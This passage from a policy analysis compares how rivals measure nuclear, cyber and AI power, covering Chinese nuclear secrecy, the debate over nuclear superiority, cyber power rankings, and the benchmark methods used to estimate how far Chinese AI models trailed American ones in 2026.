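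Hiding warheads among empty silos has a similar effect. The Azure Forum's *Assessing China's Nuclear Trajectory* gives the example of China scattering 25 warheads among 246 new silos. If the United States aimed two warheads at every silo, it would use 492, almost a third of what New START allowed it to deploy, and eight or nine Chinese warheads would typically survive. SALT II's counting rules would not have worked well here, because the number of silos is a poor guide to the number of weapons.

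China is also ambiguous about what would make it retaliate. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the experts Cunningham and Fravel interviewed disagreed about whether it would use them in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. They indicated that the government had decided and would not reveal its decision. Cunningham and Fravel call this "limited ambiguity" and think it could backfire, because American planners who doubt the promise may prepare to destroy China's missiles early in a crisis, which China wants to prevent.

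First-strike uncertainty is a vulnerable deterrent because the attacker's doubt depends on how well it can locate its rival's weapons. Most of the Chinese experts thought that the United States lacked the intelligence to find their mobile missiles, however fast or accurate its weapons became. They worried more about American missile defences, which could intercept the few missiles left after an attack. They disagreed about how much retaliation was enough. Wu thought uncertainty was still sufficient, another expert wanted at least ten missiles to be able to get through, and one participant in a separate dialogue wanted 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors.

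Cunningham and Fravel expected China to expand its nuclear arsenal only modestly, perhaps to between 100 and 200 missiles able to reach the United States. Outside analysts put China's total stockpile at about 260 warheads in 2015. The Pentagon estimated that it had passed 600 by mid-2024 and was on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Scholars who had predicted that China would not accept nuclear inferiority forever were more accurate about the numbers.

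China could be building more missiles without having changed its aim. Suppose it wants ten missiles to get through, one missile in ten survives a first strike, and half the survivors get past the defences. It then needs 200 missiles. If better surveillance reduces survival to one in twenty, it needs 400. A country that wanted to match the United States, or to fight and win a nuclear war, would also build more missiles, so we cannot infer the purpose from the count alone. The build-up does suggest that China's leaders no longer trust a handful of missiles and an attacker's doubts to keep them safe. Secrecy made up for small numbers for several decades, but it becomes less reliable as the other side's surveillance improves.

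### Whether the stronger side wins crises

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic argument against judging deterrence by warhead counts in a 1979 article, "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter". In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy its enemy's cities, so the stronger side was also safer. Once both sides have a secure second strike, the weaker side can destroy the stronger even while losing, and the stronger side cannot change that by adding warheads. The outcome of a crisis then depends on how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will take.

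Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, accepts that crises are contests in risk-taking but argues that a state with nuclear superiority will run more risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. Suppose winning a crisis is worth 10 to each side and backing down is worth nothing, while war would mean a loss of 50 for the stronger side and 100 for the weaker side. If standing firm carries a risk *r* of war, the stronger side will stand firm as long as 10 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 50 × *r*, or up to a risk of about 17 per cent, while the weaker side will give in at about 9 per cent.

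The advantage disappears if the weaker side values winning twice as much, at 20, because its limit then also rises to 17 per cent. It also disappears if leaders see no real difference between a loss of 50 and a loss of 100 because either would end their country. Jervis and Kroenig disagree mainly about this second point. Charles Glaser, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, thinks that counting warheads, ruined cities and deaths does not answer the older argument.

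The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it is to settle from history whether superiority matters. The United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, which suggests that superiority worked. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, object that such accounts leave out concessions by the stronger side. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. On the first day of the crisis, he had also asked his advisers what difference the missiles in Cuba made, given that the Soviet Union could already blow up the United States, but he still ran a serious risk of war to remove them.

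Kroenig tried to use statistics to look beyond single cases. He took 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided them into pairs of opponents, and recorded each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional military strength. In a 2018 chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that the superior side was more than ten times as likely as the inferior side to achieve its basic goals.

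*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached the opposite conclusion from different data. Sechser and Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that another state change something, such as giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat tells it not to act. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that targets don't believe nuclear threats because the weapons are useless for seizing territory and a state would lose more by using them than it could gain in most disputes. They later found that nuclear superiority gave no advantage either.

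In a blog exchange that spring, Kroenig (2013) attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's data because some of their results implied that military weakness helps a state coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013) that researchers should judge data by how it was collected, not by whether the results are surprising. They also criticised Kroenig's own dataset for counting Cuba twice, as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed even though the United States had far more warheads. Kroenig paired the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France and ignored the American arsenal that protected them, so a case against superiority became four observations in its favour. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that his result disappears once they account for alliances.

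Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis after correcting a coding error that had grouped the observations wrongly. They also used a method better suited to small samples. The p-value, which is the probability of finding at least as strong a relationship if superiority made no difference, rose from 0.003 to 0.072, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But a secure second strike was consistently associated with winning. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, a limitation that also applies to their own finding.

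More data of the same kind might not help. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) points out that governments consider the balance before they enter a crisis. A weak state that expects to lose will usually stay out unless it cares a lot about the issue. The states that remain as a crisis escalates are therefore likely to be fairly evenly matched in combined strength and commitment, and the military balance will not predict which of them wins. The balance could still have mattered a lot to the states that stayed out, but neither dataset records them.

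These studies also examine who gets their way in a dispute, which is different from whether anyone can safely start a nuclear war. Kroenig thinks superiority matters even when both sides have secure second-strike forces. If he is right, a leader gains some bargaining power, but the follower can still retaliate.

### Enough instead of equal

Preble and Ruiz call the alternative to superiority "sufficiency", which means having a secure second strike and not seeking more. The United States, Russia and China could all have this at once, because each can keep enough missiles on hidden submarines to retaliate without matching the other two. Preble and Ruiz limit the argument to attacks on a country's own territory. It is harder to believe that a government would sacrifice its own cities for an ally's, which is one reason American strategists have often wanted more than sufficiency.

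Under sufficiency, each side needs to know much less about the other than a treaty on equal numbers would require. A possible attacker has to believe that it cannot escape retaliation. The defender has to believe this too, because a government that expects to lose its weapons may feel pressure to use them first. Khrushchev's bluff worked on the Americans, but it could not reassure his own government, which knew how few missiles it had. The two sides don't need to know the exact ratio of their forces, but they do need some knowledge of which weapons would survive a first strike, and this is harder to observe than the number of launchers.

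A country that was behind in AI could use its AI to deter the leader only if it could always do unacceptable harm with it, however large the lead became. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because a warhead of 1960s design can still destroy a city. An AI system might lose most of its value as a threat once the other side had a better one for defence. To deter an attack, the system would also have to be able to survive one. Copies of a model's weights are easy to store in many places, but running the model at scale takes data centres and power supplies, which are much easier to find and disable.

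The leader would also have to believe that the threat existed. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese article on American military AI and strategic stability, note that military AI consists largely of software, which can sit inside ordinary computing facilities where the usual methods of arms inspection will not find it. Hiding an AI system this way could help it survive, but American planners would not know what the hidden system could do. Even when they could not find a Chinese missile, they knew what it would do if it reached a city. One proposal avoids some of these problems by having the follower threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects, which does not require comparable AI of its own.

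A nuclear-armed country that had fallen behind in AI might still deter attacks on its survival by threatening nuclear retaliation, but that threat would hardly deter industrial espionage or prevent a modest loss of influence. This protection would last only while the weapons remained hard to find. Ding and Jiang warn that AI-assisted surveillance could make China's missile bases and submarines easier to locate and destroy. A large enough lead in AI could therefore weaken nuclear deterrence even if neither side built another warhead.

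## Cyber power, where no measure was agreed

Governments have been breaking into each other's computers for about four decades but still have no agreed way to compare their ability to do so. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal counted at least 29 countries with military or intelligence units for offensive hacking. Cyber power is the ability to pursue national aims through computer networks. Like AI, it consists largely of software and skilled people, which satellites cannot photograph, so its history gives some idea of how rivals behave when they cannot measure each other's strength.

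### Why there is little to count

The closest thing to a warhead in cyber conflict is an exploit, a piece of code or a technique that uses a flaw in software to get past its defences. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not know about. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cyber Arms Control*, updates and patches interrupt attacks, so armed forces and intelligence agencies are always looking for new flaws. If a state has 20 working exploits, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being disabled by a patch in any month, about 11 will still work after a year (20 × 0.95¹²). A year-old count of missiles is still roughly right, but a year-old count of these exploits would be almost double the true number, or far too low if the state had found 30 new flaws in the meantime.

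Showing an exploit also ruins it. Król, in *Look Toward Norms, Not Treaties, to Regulate Digital Weapons*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which deter when they are visible, with digital weapons, which work only when hidden. Adversaries can even copy an exposed exploit and use it themselves, which they can't do with a missile they have only seen. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had built. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. North Korean hackers used the exploit in May. Russian military intelligence used it in June, in an attack that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide.

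Many cyber weapons also work against only one target. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days to reach the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It spread to about 100,000 computers but did physical damage only where it found the equipment that Natanz used. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) calls this a lack of "universal lethality". The paper also asks how anyone could count weapons that cannot be destroyed and that their owners could, in theory, keep regenerating.

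The damage from a cyberattack also depends on the victim. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A more modern grid without manual controls might have stayed down much longer after the same attack, so even someone who knew everything about the attacker's tools could not have predicted the damage from that alone.

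Borghard and Lonergan think the skill of a country's hackers may be easier to judge than its stock of tools. But skill is a quality, not a quantity, and they doubt a treaty could limit it, especially when private companies and individuals also have it.

### Two rankings

Researchers at Harvard made the most ambitious attempt to put a number on cyber power. The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (2020) covers 30 countries and seven objectives, using 32 indicators of intent and 27 of capability. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, kept the 30 countries but used 29 capability indicators and eight objectives:

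- watching domestic groups
- defending national networks
- controlling information
- collecting foreign intelligence
- building up commercial technology
- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- shaping international norms and technical standards
- amassing wealth, for example by stealing cryptocurrency

They put the capability indicators on a common scale and average those that bear on each objective. They then multiply the average by a score for the country's intent to pursue that objective, and add up the results:

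cyber power = sum over the eight objectives of (intent × average capability)

Intent runs from 0 to 1 and capability from 0 to 100. A country with a capability of 40 for some objective scores 12 if its intent is 0.3 and 24 if its intent is 0.6, so it can double its score without becoming any more capable.

Many of the questions about intent have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the country's military planning documents acknowledge that it has the relevant capability, whether the objective appears in more than one national strategy, and whether anyone has publicly attributed at least one such attack to the country. Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th between the two editions because its intent rose from 16th to 3rd, while its capability stayed level. The country had made its intent public in several ways. *Vietnam Strengthens Cyber Capabilities for Political Stability, National Defence, and Socio-economic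 Development* (Tran, 2024) describes a military Cyberspace Command set up in 2017, a national cybersecurity strategy from 2022, and a force of over 10,000 people who counter "wrongful views" online, mostly through propaganda. Voo and colleagues ranked Vietnam last of the 30 countries on the capability to defend its networks.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, relied on expert judgement instead of a formula. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assesses 15 countries in seven categories: their strategy, their command arrangements, their ability to gather intelligence through networks, how far they benefit from and depend on digital technology, how well they protect their systems, their influence on international cyber affairs, and their ability to attack. It then places each country in one of three tiers. Tier One countries have world-leading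 strengths in every category, Tier Two countries have them in some, and Tier Three countries have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but significant weaknesses in others. Only the United States reached Tier One.

| Country | Belfer rank, 2020 | Belfer rank, 2022 | IISS tier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | One |
| China | 2 | 2 | Two |
| Vietnam | 20 | 8 | Three |
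| Iran | 22 | 10 | Three |
| Canada | 8 | 13 | Two |
| Japan | 9 | 16 | Three |
| Israel | 11 | 19 | Two |

Both methods put the United States first, but they disagree sharply about Israel. *Israel ranked among strongest global cyber powers* (Greenwood, 2021) reports IISS's assessment that Israel has a well-developed capacity for offensive operations and will use it in a wide range of circumstances. The 2022 index ranks Israel 23rd of 30 in offensive capability and Brazil 9th. Voo and colleagues warn that countries which hide their capabilities will rank too low, and they suspect that China, Israel, Iran and North Korea all do.

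Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Iran and North Korea both rank above Israel overall. They rank higher partly because their attacks so often become public. Iran rose 12 places partly because Voo and colleagues had begun to score the pursuit of wealth, which they measured by counting publicly reported attacks for financial gain. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored above zero, although well-known ransomware gangs operate from Russia. An index built on public reports raises the scores of countries whose attacks are exposed, and it may miss the most skilful operations.

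The two methods also define power differently. The Harvard team measures how many objectives a country pursues through computer networks, so watching its own citizens counts alongside disabling an enemy's power grid. Vietnam benefits from this definition. Japan ranks fourth in the 2022 index for commercial technology capability, but IISS considers it weak in both attack and defence because its government was slow to act, according to TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*.

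Estimates for the most secretive countries rest on very little data. Ten of the 2022 capability indicators had gaps, and Voo and colleagues estimated North Korea's value for all ten. They also estimated the size of military cyber forces for nine of the 30 countries. IISS put North Korea in its lowest tier, saying it had few skilled hackers and ran unsophisticated operations, but experts told NK News that this underrated the country.

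IISS had a similar problem assessing the leading country, the United States. It judged the United States at least a decade ahead of China, but described the full potential of American offensive capability as "largely undemonstrated", as quoted by Breaking Defense (2021). A lead is hard to express in years when nobody outside the government has seen much of what the leading country can do. Both rankings may help a ministry decide where to invest, but two rivals could not use them to agree that they were equal.

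### Why there is no treaty

No treaty limits the cyber weapons that states may build. *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* reports that Russia first took the subject to the United Nations in 1998, and that in 2010 Richard Clarke, who had coordinated White House cybersecurity policy, urged Americans to think seriously about arms control. Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why no agreement followed. Governments cannot measure their relative strength. They cannot predict the military effects of new techniques, which appear with little warning, whereas nuclear innovations took years to develop, often in view of rivals. They cannot detect cheating, and they would struggle to punish it.

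Cheating is probably the hardest problem to solve. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn those networks' weaknesses in the process. Under New START, Russian inspectors could count American warheads beneath a cover, but nobody has devised a comparable cover for a computer network. Spying from outside could not easily replace inspections. A satellite can take pictures without touching anything, but spying on a network means entering it, and a government that finds a rival inside cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

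To punish a violation, the victim would have to work out who broke the rules, persuade the treaty's other parties, and find a proportionate response, possibly long afterward.

The lack of a measure does not fully explain why governments have not agreed to limit cyber weapons, because a complete ban does not require one. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons without counting anyone's stocks or setting up inspections, although the Soviet Union signed and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. A ban on hacking tools is less attractive because governments also use them for espionage, which none of them wants to give up. Governments also disagree about what they would be limiting. Russia and China wanted rules on "information security", which covers political content as well as attacks on machines, and Western governments saw this as a licence for censorship.

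Governments have made more progress on limiting the use of cyber tools than on limiting the tools themselves. Helene Pleil and her colleagues recommend focusing on use, in research covered by Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. China-US Focus reports that such theft seemed to taper off over the following year, though the decline may have begun before the agreement. Also in 2015, a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed that states should not deliberately damage each other's critical infrastructure, but Russia attacked Ukraine's electricity supply five months later.

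### Constant contact

In 2018 the US military stopped relying mainly on threats of punishment to prevent cyberattacks that fall short of war. US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement", which means operating against hostile hackers continuously instead of waiting to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon's strategy that year added "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, sometimes inside foreign networks. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for a Russian company in St Petersburg that spread political disinformation.

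Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of the scholars behind the doctrine, argued that deterrence suits nuclear weapons because success means nothing happens. Computer networks connect rivals continuously, so a defender who waits steadily loses ground. The doctrine also avoids a measurement problem. A threat to retaliate is persuasive only if the other side has some idea what the retaliation would do, and hackers cannot demonstrate an attack without spoiling it. Fischerkeller and Harknett expected rivals to learn each other's limits through repeated contact and settle into a tacit "agreed competition" below the level of war.

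Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, shows how far rivals can go in this competition. Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies announced that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers were hard to spot because they mostly used tools already on the victims' systems. Many of the targets had little value for espionage, so the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China publicly denied involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva which the Americans took as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had made preparations of its own by placing code in Russia's power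 grid.

The owner of this kind of hidden access may lose it at any moment, as China did when the victims began to clean their systems. That makes a crisis less stable, because the owner has a reason to use the access early if war looks likely. But striking first gains fairly little, because turning off a rival's water pumps does not destroy the missiles and submarines it can use to retaliate. A first strike on civilian networks therefore does not protect the attacker in the way that shooting first could save the shooter's life in Schelling's gunfight, though a strike on the systems that control nuclear weapons might.

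### Whether restraint or weakness kept the peace

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first major war between two countries with serious experience of cyber conflict. About an hour before the ground attack, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In April they tried to black out an area with about two million people, but Ukrainian defenders stopped them. In December 2023 they knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers, and full service took days to return.

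These attacks were serious, but none changed the course of the war. Seven months into it, Voo and colleagues noted that Russian cyberattacks had been smaller in scale than expected. By November 2022, according to Ukraine's prime minister, missile strikes had disabled almost half of the country's energy system, far more than hackers had ever disabled. The 2020 index was a poor guide to what followed, having ranked Russia 4th and Ukraine 29th out of 30. The 2022 edition, published after the invasion, ranked Ukraine second in the world for defence. Ukraine had learned from years of Russian attacks, moved government data to servers abroad, and received help from American companies and military teams.

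States may have avoided a larger cyber war because they learned to restrain themselves without an agreed measure of cyber power. There is some evidence for this from June 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran, and the US military reportedly launched a cyberattack instead. Iran did not escalate in response. Both governments seem to have understood that a cyberattack was less serious than bombing, although no treaty or index established this.

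The other explanation is that cyber effects were too modest to start or win a war, and that nuclear weapons deterred anything worse. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to measure military cyber power* (2018) observes that the great majority of military cyber operations have sought only a short-lived battlefield advantage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review reserved the right to consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. Many readers took this to cover an extreme cyberattack.

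The war in Ukraine supports the second explanation, at least its claim that cyberattacks have modest effects. Russia was bombing power stations, so it had no evident reason to spare them from hackers, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to threaten it with. If Russian hackers could have done as much damage as the missiles, they presumably would have. Russia's failure to attempt anything similar against infrastructure in NATO countries is harder to interpret, because either weak cyber capabilities or fear of nuclear or conventional retaliation could explain it.

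The limited damage from cyberattacks probably did more than nuclear weapons to prevent cyber war, because countries without nuclear weapons have also avoided it. In 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. The company replaced the machines and kept pumping oil, and Saudi Arabia did not go to war over the attack.

Tacit restraint may still have helped in particular crises, as it seems to have done in 2019, but it has not been seriously tested, because no government has had to give up a cyberattack that would have won it a war. That could change if cyberattacks become more effective, for instance because AI models can break into well-defended networks without human help. Rivals would then have more to gain from attacking first, and they still couldn't tell who was ahead.

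## How far China's AI models trailed America's in 2026

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Outsiders could test it for as long as they liked, which gave them far more access than American and Soviet inspectors had to the other side's missiles. Evaluators still disagreed about how far it trailed the best American models.

Most estimates expressed the gap as a lag, the time between one side reaching a level of capability and its rival reaching it. The longest came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimated a lag of three to six months on standard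 reasoning benchmarks, where V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described that estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggested that the gap was larger than DeepSeek admitted.

Other evaluators reported the gap between the two countries' best models as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that the American lead was 2.7 per cent in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the lead at about 3 per cent. The two countries look almost at parity by these percentages, but not by CAISI's figure. Most of the disagreement comes from how the evaluators turned test results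 into a single number.

### From test results to one number

CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

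The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, and to 95 per cent if it exceeds it by 3.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI collected the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. A task that few models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

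The odds of success are the probability of solving a task divided by the probability of failing it, which under this formula is e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio between their odds:

odds for model 1 ÷ odds for model 2 = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

The ratio of two models' odds of solving a task is therefore the same however hard the task is. CAISI sets its ability scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point lead means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is between about 11 and 18 if the errors are independent.

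Fourteen times the odds of success can produce a small gap in scores on one test and a large gap on another, depending on how hard the tasks are. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99 per cent of the time, and on a hard one that V4 solves 5 per cent of the time, it would succeed 43 per cent of the time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these easy and hard tasks, V4 would score about 48 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 71 per cent.

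### Percentages of an arbitrary scale

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A lead of 39 points implies that the American model would win this share of the votes between them:

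1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 per cent

Stanford's 2.7 per cent is 39 divided by 1,464. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes, so the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would become 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000 the lead would become 8.4 per cent. The American model would still win 56 per cent of the votes. The same arithmetic applied to CAISI's scores would put GPT-5.5 58 per cent ahead of V4, and that figure would mean just as little. (Stanford gives the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 in another, presumably because one calculation divides by the leader's rating and the other by the follower's.)

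A 56 per cent share of the votes is a modest lead, and it measures which answers the website's users prefer. If someone asks a question that both models can answer well, the vote depends on style, so the result is weak evidence of which model could break into a network or design an experiment. Stanford also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their ratings by adapting models to the site. The gap had grown during the previous year, according to Stanford's data. In February 2025 the leading American model was only 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, which implies winning 51 per cent of the votes.

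Bloomberg's figure has a firmer basis because it comes from LiveBench, a collection of tasks on which a score of zero is meaningful, so the gap can legitimately be given as a percentage. In September, DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The gap had been about 15 per cent early in the year and 9 per cent in May, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and 6 per cent in June, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

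That trend probably exaggerates how much ground the Chinese companies gained, because scores bunch together as they approach 100. Suppose the leader always has twice the follower's odds of solving a task. When the follower scores 50, the leader scores 67, and the follower is 25 per cent behind. When the follower reaches 90, the leader reaches only 95, and the follower is 5 per cent behind. The reported gap shrinks by four-fifths even though the ratio of their odds stays the same. The Chinese companies may well have caught up to some extent, but a gap measured as a percentage of the top score also narrows when the test becomes too easy, so it cannot show how much they gained. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, warned that such rankings change.

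### How the weights decide the verdict

CAISI's published scores for V4 show that its measured gap with American models depends heavily on the choice of test. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful third model to compare because CAISI thought DeepSeek's own benchmarks made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
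|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software: PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

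In mathematics, V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests. But it solved less than half as many hacking tasks as GPT-5.5 and scored 33 points lower in abstract reasoning.

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight when it fitted its formula, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark in the table, counted as much as mathematics, with three. A simple average of the scores is cruder than CAISI's method, but it shows how other weights would change the result.

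| Weighting | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 (points) | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 20 | 8 |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14 | 5 |
| Four domains, without abstract reasoning | 17 | 5 |
| Mathematics and science only | 4 | −2 |

V4 is well behind both American models when the five domains are weighted equally. When only mathematics and science count, it is close to the first and slightly ahead of the second, which was less than three months old. Both weightings are reasonable, because users have different priorities. A ministry of education might care most about science and mathematics, while a general staff might care most about hacking. The results differ because AI capability is jagged, meaning that a model can be far above human level at one task and poor at a similar one. In 2025 a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad,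 while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right half the time. Item response theory gives each model a single ability score, so the measured gap between two models with different strengths depends on the mix of tasks.

CAISI found a similar pattern in earlier Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, scored 93 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, against 92 for GPT-5, and was half a point behind on a test of general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 per cent, against GPT-5's 74.

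The American and Soviet governments had the same problem with throw-weight and accuracy, but they could agree on how many warheads to count for each missile. Two governments negotiating over AI would each have a reason to propose weights that favoured their own models' strengths, or that hid those strengths if the treaty set a ceiling.

### Public tests and secret ones

CAISI attributes the difference between its result and DeepSeek's to its use of some tests that were not public. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train a model on similar questions until its score improves. Only a few outsiders have had access to ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" questions. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published it. In that benchmark, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. V4 was 7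 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 34 points behind on PortBench.

CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. The research group Epoch AI has also noted evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks open-weight developers may work harder at raising their scores on public ones.

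But secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. V4 trailed by the most on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses challenges from a public website. On most of the benchmarks where V4 looked equal, every good model scores above 90 per cent, which leaves little room for a gap. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are both secret and hard, and we cannot tell from CAISI's results whether secrecy or difficulty matters more.

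Outsiders must also trust whoever runs a secret test. DeepSeek cannot check PortBench for faulty questions, which are common even in well-known public benchmarks. Stanford reports a review of nine such benchmarks, in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2 to 42 per cent. If CAISI published PortBench for others to check, developers could train on it. Disclosing a test can therefore ruin it, much as disclosing an exploit ruins the exploit, although the model that takes the test still works as before.

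### Evaluators with a stake

DeepSeek competes for customers, so it has an interest in a small gap, while the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in a large one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. It also described CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. During the missile gap, the US Air Force had the opposite incentive, to show America behind, but it too had a stake in the result it was estimating.

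CAISI took several steps that make deliberate bias less likely. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out a faulty set-up. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also published results that favoured DeepSeek, finding that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

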